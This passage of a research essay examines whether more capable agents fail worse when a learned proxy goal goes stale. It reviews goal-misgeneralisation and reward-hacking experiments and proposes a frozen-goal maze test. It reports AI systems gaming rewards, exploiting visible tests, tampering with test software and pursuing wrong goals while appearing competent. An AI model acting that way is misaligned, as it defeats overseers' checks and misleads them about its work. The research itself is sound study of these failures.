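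More capability should therefore help when it makes an agent better at noticing that something has changed and at learning from evidence about the intended goal, but getting better at running or steering doesn't improve either of these abilities.

Some evidence suggests that stronger language models make better use of what they learn about an environment. Wang and colleagues also tested their system with GPT-5.4 on household tasks (ALFWorld) and science tasks (ScienceWorld) whose rules stay fixed. The table shows the gain in success, in percentage points. EvoBelief is compared with the frozen system, and WorldEvolver with a simple agent that keeps no lasting knowledge. In the rows marked "with memory", every system could also look up steps from earlier episodes.

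| Tasks | EvoBelief, Haiku 4.5 | EvoBelief, GPT-5.4 | WorldEvolver, Haiku 4.5 | WorldEvolver, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 23.9 | 31.3 | 1.5 | 15.7 |
| Household, with memory | 11.2 | 21.6 | 13.4 | 22.4 |
| Science | 17.8 | 17.8 | −3.3 | 24.5 |
| Science, with memory | 21.1 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 21.1 |

With WorldEvolver, GPT-5.4 gained more than Haiku 4.5 in all four comparisons. With EvoBelief the results were mixed, perhaps because ordinary code does much of the testing and withdrawing of rules. GPT-5.4 also had more room to improve on the science tasks, since the simple agent did worse with it than with Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in more than capability, and nothing changed during these tasks. Only Haiku 4.5 took the test with the switched key, so these results don't show whether a stronger model would have detected the switch sooner.

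What triggers a correction matters as well as its quality. A more skilled agent does more damage before a correction that comes after a fixed time, but if the correction comes after a fixed number of mistakes, skill doesn't add to the damage and can speed the recovery. In the earlier anti-expert example, a supervisor who steps in only at the end finds the clumsy follower with −3 points and the skilled one with −18. If each instead stops following after its third penalty, both have −2 at that point (one point for the first sphere, minus three), and the skilled one has more time left to earn points if it can learn the right order.

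## What the experiments share and which explanations they leave open

To test the strict form of the claim, an experiment needs a proxy that the agent learned, a change that makes the proxy stale, several levels of capability, and a learned goal that stays the same across those levels. The table shows how far each main experiment meets these requirements. For experiments that didn't vary capability, the last column only compares the true score before and after the change.

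| Case | Did the agent learn the proxy? | Did the environment change? | Which capability varied? | Same goal at every level? | Did the true score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and cheese mazes (Langosco and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | None | No comparison | After the change |
| Anti-expert (Shah and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | None | No comparison | After the change, to below random play |
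| Woodcutter (Shah and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, through its own cutting | Training time | No | As skill rose, but it recovered |
| Traffic, pandemic, diabetes, Riverraid (Pan and colleagues) | No | No | Mainly network size | No | In five of nine cases as networks grew |
| Reward models, more search (Gao and colleagues) | The reward model did | Yes, as the policy moved | Search pressure | Yes, a frozen reward model | As search increased |
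| Reward models, larger policy (Gao and colleagues) | The reward model did | Yes, as the policy moved | Policy size | Yes, a frozen reward model | No sooner for the larger policy |
| Waterbirds and CelebA (Sagawa and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for rare groups | Network size | No | On rare groups, with reweighted training |
| Redefined π (McKenzie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Model size | No | In the contest's larger models |
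| Longer reasoning (Gema and colleagues) | Unclear | Irrelevant text added | Length of reasoning | Same weights | For some models |
| Longer search for code (Zhao and colleagues) | No | No | Number of search steps | Same weights and tests | Clearly in one run |
| Flawed coding tests (Beigi and colleagues) | No | No | Model size, training time | No | As training continued |

None of these experiments clearly combines a learned proxy, a real change that makes it stale, and different levels of capability in the same agent. In CoinRun, the mazes and the anti-expert test, the agents had learned their own proxies and met a real change, but no one varied how well the same agent could move. Pan and colleagues varied capability widely, but they wrote the proxies and trained a new agent for each setting. The image classifiers and the models that read a new value of π come in many sizes, but each size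 may have learned something different. The studies of longer reasoning and longer search keep the weights fixed, but neither clearly involves a learned proxy that went stale.

These experiments also never vary planning and control separately in one agent. None changes the relation between a learned proxy and the true reward step by step from helpful to harmful, although the anti-expert reverses that relation once, for one agent.

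### Lost skill or a wrong goal

An agent that does badly after a change may simply have lost its skill. We can check this by looking at its proxy score in the new situation, since a mouse that has lost its skill won't reliably reach the corner either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the agents that did badly by the true reward still scored well on the proxy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, so lost skill can't explain either result.

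It remains a possible explanation where choosing a target takes skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. A better estimate reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent wastes less effort on targets it can't reach and is more likely to reject a target that makes no sense in the new setting. More skill can therefore change which targets such an agent pursues. The agent that followed the anti-expert poses a similar difficulty, since it could not work out the route without a guide.

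The distinction is harder to draw outside games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes, for example, a system that learned to call a tumour malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. On more varied photographs, it no longer predicts malignancy competently. We could say that it competently detects rulers or that it has lost its ability to diagnose tumours, and its accuracy fits both descriptions.

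### Selection by competence

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still acts competently. A collection of such cases will therefore contain few weak agents, whatever effect capability has on how badly agents fail.

Suppose researchers train 100 weak agents and 100 strong ones, and half of each group learns the wrong goal. After the change, 30% of the weak agents and 90% of the strong ones keep their skill, whichever goal they learned. The researchers will find 15 cases of goal misgeneralisation among the weak agents and 45 among the strong. The strong agents will seem three times as prone to it, although both groups learned the wrong goal equally often.

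Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by plotting every agent's preference against its remaining skill, including agents that were no longer competent. Some agents lost their skill when a blue line replaced the yellow one, and a list of competent failures would have left them out. The researchers also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for the yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

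Selection of this kind can't explain the traffic merge result, because Pan and colleagues compared the true scores of small and large networks without first discarding the incompetent ones.

### Erratic choices

For the maze agents that Brown and Young trained, an agent's choices between some pairs of objects usually predicted its choices between the rest. This would be unlikely if the agents' failures after a change were mostly erratic.

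Their method also distinguishes erratic behaviour from a preference. Each attempt ends when the agent reaches one of the two objects or runs out of time after 200 steps. An agent that wanders will often reach neither object, while a competent agent with no preference will reach each about half the time.

For language models, erratic error is still a serious alternative explanation. In the study of longer reasoning, accuracy fell when the prompt contained irrelevant statements. The model may have followed a misleading cue more consistently, or its answers may have become more scattered, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

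### A higher starting point

A stronger agent's performance can drop more simply because it started higher. This explanation fits most of the image classifiers surveyed by Miller and colleagues, where models that did better before a shift usually still did better after it. It doesn't fit the traffic merge, because the larger networks ended with a lower true reward than the smaller ones.

An agent's starting point can also make it look safer than it is. The larger of the two policies that Gao and colleagues tested started out better and gained less from optimization, but the proxy overstated both policies' quality by about the same amount. Someone who saw only the gains might conclude that the larger policy was making less use of the reward model.

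### A misspecified reward

A footnote in Langosco and colleagues' paper gives a way to tell a stale proxy from a misspecified reward. Researchers can score the agent with its original training reward after the situation changes. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly, whereas one that exploits a misspecified reward scores well.

In CoinRun, an agent gets no reward for standing at the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it, so the failure comes from the agent's goal. In the traffic merge, the failure comes from the training reward, which is high when the cars stop on the ramp. The coding models that Beigi and colleagues trained also scored well on the flawed tests used to reward them. The traffic and coding experiments show what happens when an agent gets better at maximising a bad reward, which is only indirect evidence about stale proxies.

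The reward models fall between the two, since they are stale proxies themselves but misspecified rewards for the policies trained on them. Outside evaluators usually can't make this check for commercial coding agents because they don't have the training reward.

### Different networks, different proxies

Agents of different sizes may learn different goals. Pan and colleagues trained each size of agent from scratch, and gave larger agents both a larger network for choosing actions and a larger critic for estimating future reward. They define optimisation power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, which covers what it can learn as well as how well it acts. Their experiments therefore show that larger networks often ended up with worse policies, but not that a given policy became worse when the agent carried it out more skilfully.

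Even at a fixed model size, the learned proxy can change with the training constraint. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's implicit reward depended more on summary length when the model was small, and also when a tight KL budget kept it close to its starting point. To hold a goal fixed, an experimenter has to stop training before varying capability.

### Memorisation and overtraining

Memorisation is probably the main reason large networks did worse on rare groups in the waterbird experiments, but it is a poor explanation for the wrong goals in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Ordinary training in that paper generated new mazes for each round, so the agent had little opportunity to memorise them. Much longer training also made the agents slightly more robust in the cheese-and-dish task, whereas overtraining should have made them less robust.

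For Riverraid, the misspecified reward is a simpler explanation than overtraining. The true reward rose and then fell as training went on, which resembles overtraining, but the proxy reward kept improving at the expense of the true reward, so the agent was still getting better at what its training rewarded.

### Random seeds

A difference between one small network and one large one may be due to luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents in the yellow-line maze with different seeds, and the agents behaved differently. One preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in only one colour channel.

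If 30% of small networks and 50% of large ones learn the wrong goal, researchers would need about 93 networks of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rare outcomes require many more. If one agent in 512 behaves unusually, researchers would need to train about 1,530 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

Experiments of this size are possible in small environments. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut the time needed to train an agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. At that rate, training the 186 networks in the example would take 124 hours, compared with 7,440 in the original maze. They note that training a frontier model this many times would be infeasible, so a result about one such model might not hold if its developers retrained it with another seed.

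### What sceptical reviews conclude

Hadshar called the evidence for goal misgeneralisation "currently weak" in 2023, after reviewing the literature and interviewing six AI researchers, none of whom was a sceptic about existential risk from AI. Every example she found came from a demonstration, and none had caused real-world harm. Some of the demonstrations involved crude differences between training and testing, such as cheese that was always in one corner during training but not during testing. She also objected that the experiments show only behaviour, which might come from a simple rule rather than a goal.

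Other work answers some of this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents still learned the wrong goal when a small share of the training mazes had the cheese outside its usual location, so the failure can occur even when training includes some counterexamples. A rule as simple as "go to the upper right" does not easily explain the coherent preferences that Brown and Young found. Mini and colleagues found and altered parts of a maze agent's network that track the cheese. This gives evidence from inside an agent, but it pointed to several competing targets.

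Hadshar's point about realism still applies to most learned-proxy experiments, which use small mazes and games. Newer coding agents do realistic work, but the evidence doesn't show whether a stale proxy explains their cheating. Hadshar cites work by Pan and colleagues as a sign that reward hacking may get worse as agents become more capable, and rightly treats that work as evidence about misspecified rewards.

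She also argues that systems which lose their abilities along with their goals are unlikely to be deployed. This offers some reassurance about the tumour classifier, which fails on an ordinary varied test. It offers less about an agent like the one in CoinRun, which, as Trinh and colleagues point out, looks capable until deployment reveals the problem.

*EvalSafetyGap* reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety. It mainly cautions against combining four behaviors into a single rate of reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the software that runs the test, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts, architecture and tasks.

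Pooling results across benchmarks can even reverse the comparison between small and large models. Suppose that small models hack on 80% of the tasks in one benchmark and 2% in another, while large models hack on 70% and 1%. The large models hack less on both. But if researchers give the small models 100 tasks from the first benchmark and 900 from the second, and give the large models 900 and 100, the pooled rates are 9.8% for the small models and 63.1% for the large ones.

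The survey recommends that researchers report how many independent runs they made, whether the agent could see the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. It also notes that stronger optimisation can improve the real target as well as the proxy, so researchers have to measure the direction of the effect instead of assuming it.

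### The conditions that remain

After these alternatives, the case for expecting a stronger agent to end up with a lower true score than a weaker one depends on four conditions:

- After the change, the proxy conflicts with the intended goal, at least among the options that a strong agent chooses.
- The agent keeps the skills it needs to reach the proxy.
- The stronger agent has the same learned goal as the weaker one.
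- No correction arrives before the damage is done. The agent doesn't learn from its losses, and nobody stops it or answers a request for help.

The conflict has to be stronger than a difference between the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a change with two numbers, β and C, where β is the share of new situations in which following the proxy perfectly can lose the agent more than C in true return. The paper proves that if such situations are rare enough in training, training can produce an agent that falls short of the best possible return by more than β·C after the change. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. This result compares the agent with a perfect one, so a less skilful agent with the same proxy might still fall short by even more, as the slow key collector did.

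The anti-expert test comes close to meeting all four conditions, but it lacks a worse follower with the same learned goal.

### An experiment with a frozen goal

A small collecting game could provide the missing comparison. The agent moves through a maze that contains equal numbers of red and blue objects, some of which have a white stripe. It earns 1 point for each striped object it collects and loses 1 for each plain one, and each collected object reappears elsewhere as the same kind. In training, all red objects have stripes and no blue ones do. The reward is correct, but an agent that seeks red objects earns the same reward in training as one that seeks striped objects.

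After training, the researchers freeze the weights and test what each agent has learned. They can use Brown and Young's method and offer each agent a plain red object and a striped blue one in 100 mazes, recording which it reaches first, if either. They should do this before looking at any true scores after the change, and include in the published results any agents with mixed or unclear preferences.

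They then vary two kinds of capability without further training. For control skill, they replace 0 to 60% of the agent's moves with random ones. For planning depth, they use an agent with a separate planner. A frozen network gives each object a value, and the planner looks 1, 4 or 16 steps ahead on an exact map of the maze. Using the same values and map at every depth prevents agents from choosing different targets because they have become better at judging which ones they can reach.

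To change the environment, the researchers put stripes on red objects with probability (1 + r)/2 and on blue ones with probability (1 − r)/2, so the correlation between being red and being worth a point is exactly r. In training r is 1, and afterwards it can take any value down to −1.

In the made-up figures below, a clumsy red-seeker collects 4 more red objects than blue ones per attempt, and a skilled one collects 16 more. The skilled stripe-seeker collects 16 more striped objects than plain ones. Each cell gives the expected level, with the drop from training in brackets.

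| r after the change | Clumsy red-seeker | Skilled red-seeker | Skilled stripe-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4 (0) | 16 (0) | 16 (0) |
| 0.5 | 2 (2) | 8 (8) | 16 (0) |
| 0 | 0 (4) | 0 (16) | 16 (0) |
| −0.5 | −2 (6) | −8 (24) | 16 (0) |
| −1 | −4 (8) | −16 (32) | 16 (0) |

If the claim is right, more skill should raise a red-seeker's level when r is positive and lower it when r is negative. The stripe-seekers provide a check, because more skill should help them at every r. If the lines for clumsy and skilled red-seekers don't cross near zero, the pair tests can show whether the agents lost their skill or switched targets. Planning and control may also have different effects, in which case the claim would hold for only one of them.

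If the agents behave as described, much of the table follows from the scoring rule, so the experiment would test whether they behave that way. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied was more likely to go for the cheese when it looked close. An agent that plans further ahead, or one that enters a different corridor by mistake, may therefore choose different targets even with the same weights.

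Because the researchers apply every skill setting to the same frozen agents, differences between seeds largely cancel out of the comparison. They still need many seeds to learn how often agents come to seek red and whether the effect of skill varies among those that do. If each agent took as long as Ramanauskas and Şimşek report, 100 agents would take about 67 hours of computing, but this game is harder to learn, so they would probably take longer. Testing each agent on 1,000 new mazes, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, would keep measurement error small.

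Among the experiments in the first table, Gao and colleagues' comparison of policy sizes is closest to this design, because both policies faced the same frozen reward model. But both policies were still learning, they started with different abilities, and the reward model became less reliable as each policy changed, at a rate the researchers did not set. They could have tested whether skill itself causes the harm by freezing the policies and choosing how closely the proxy correlated with the true objective.
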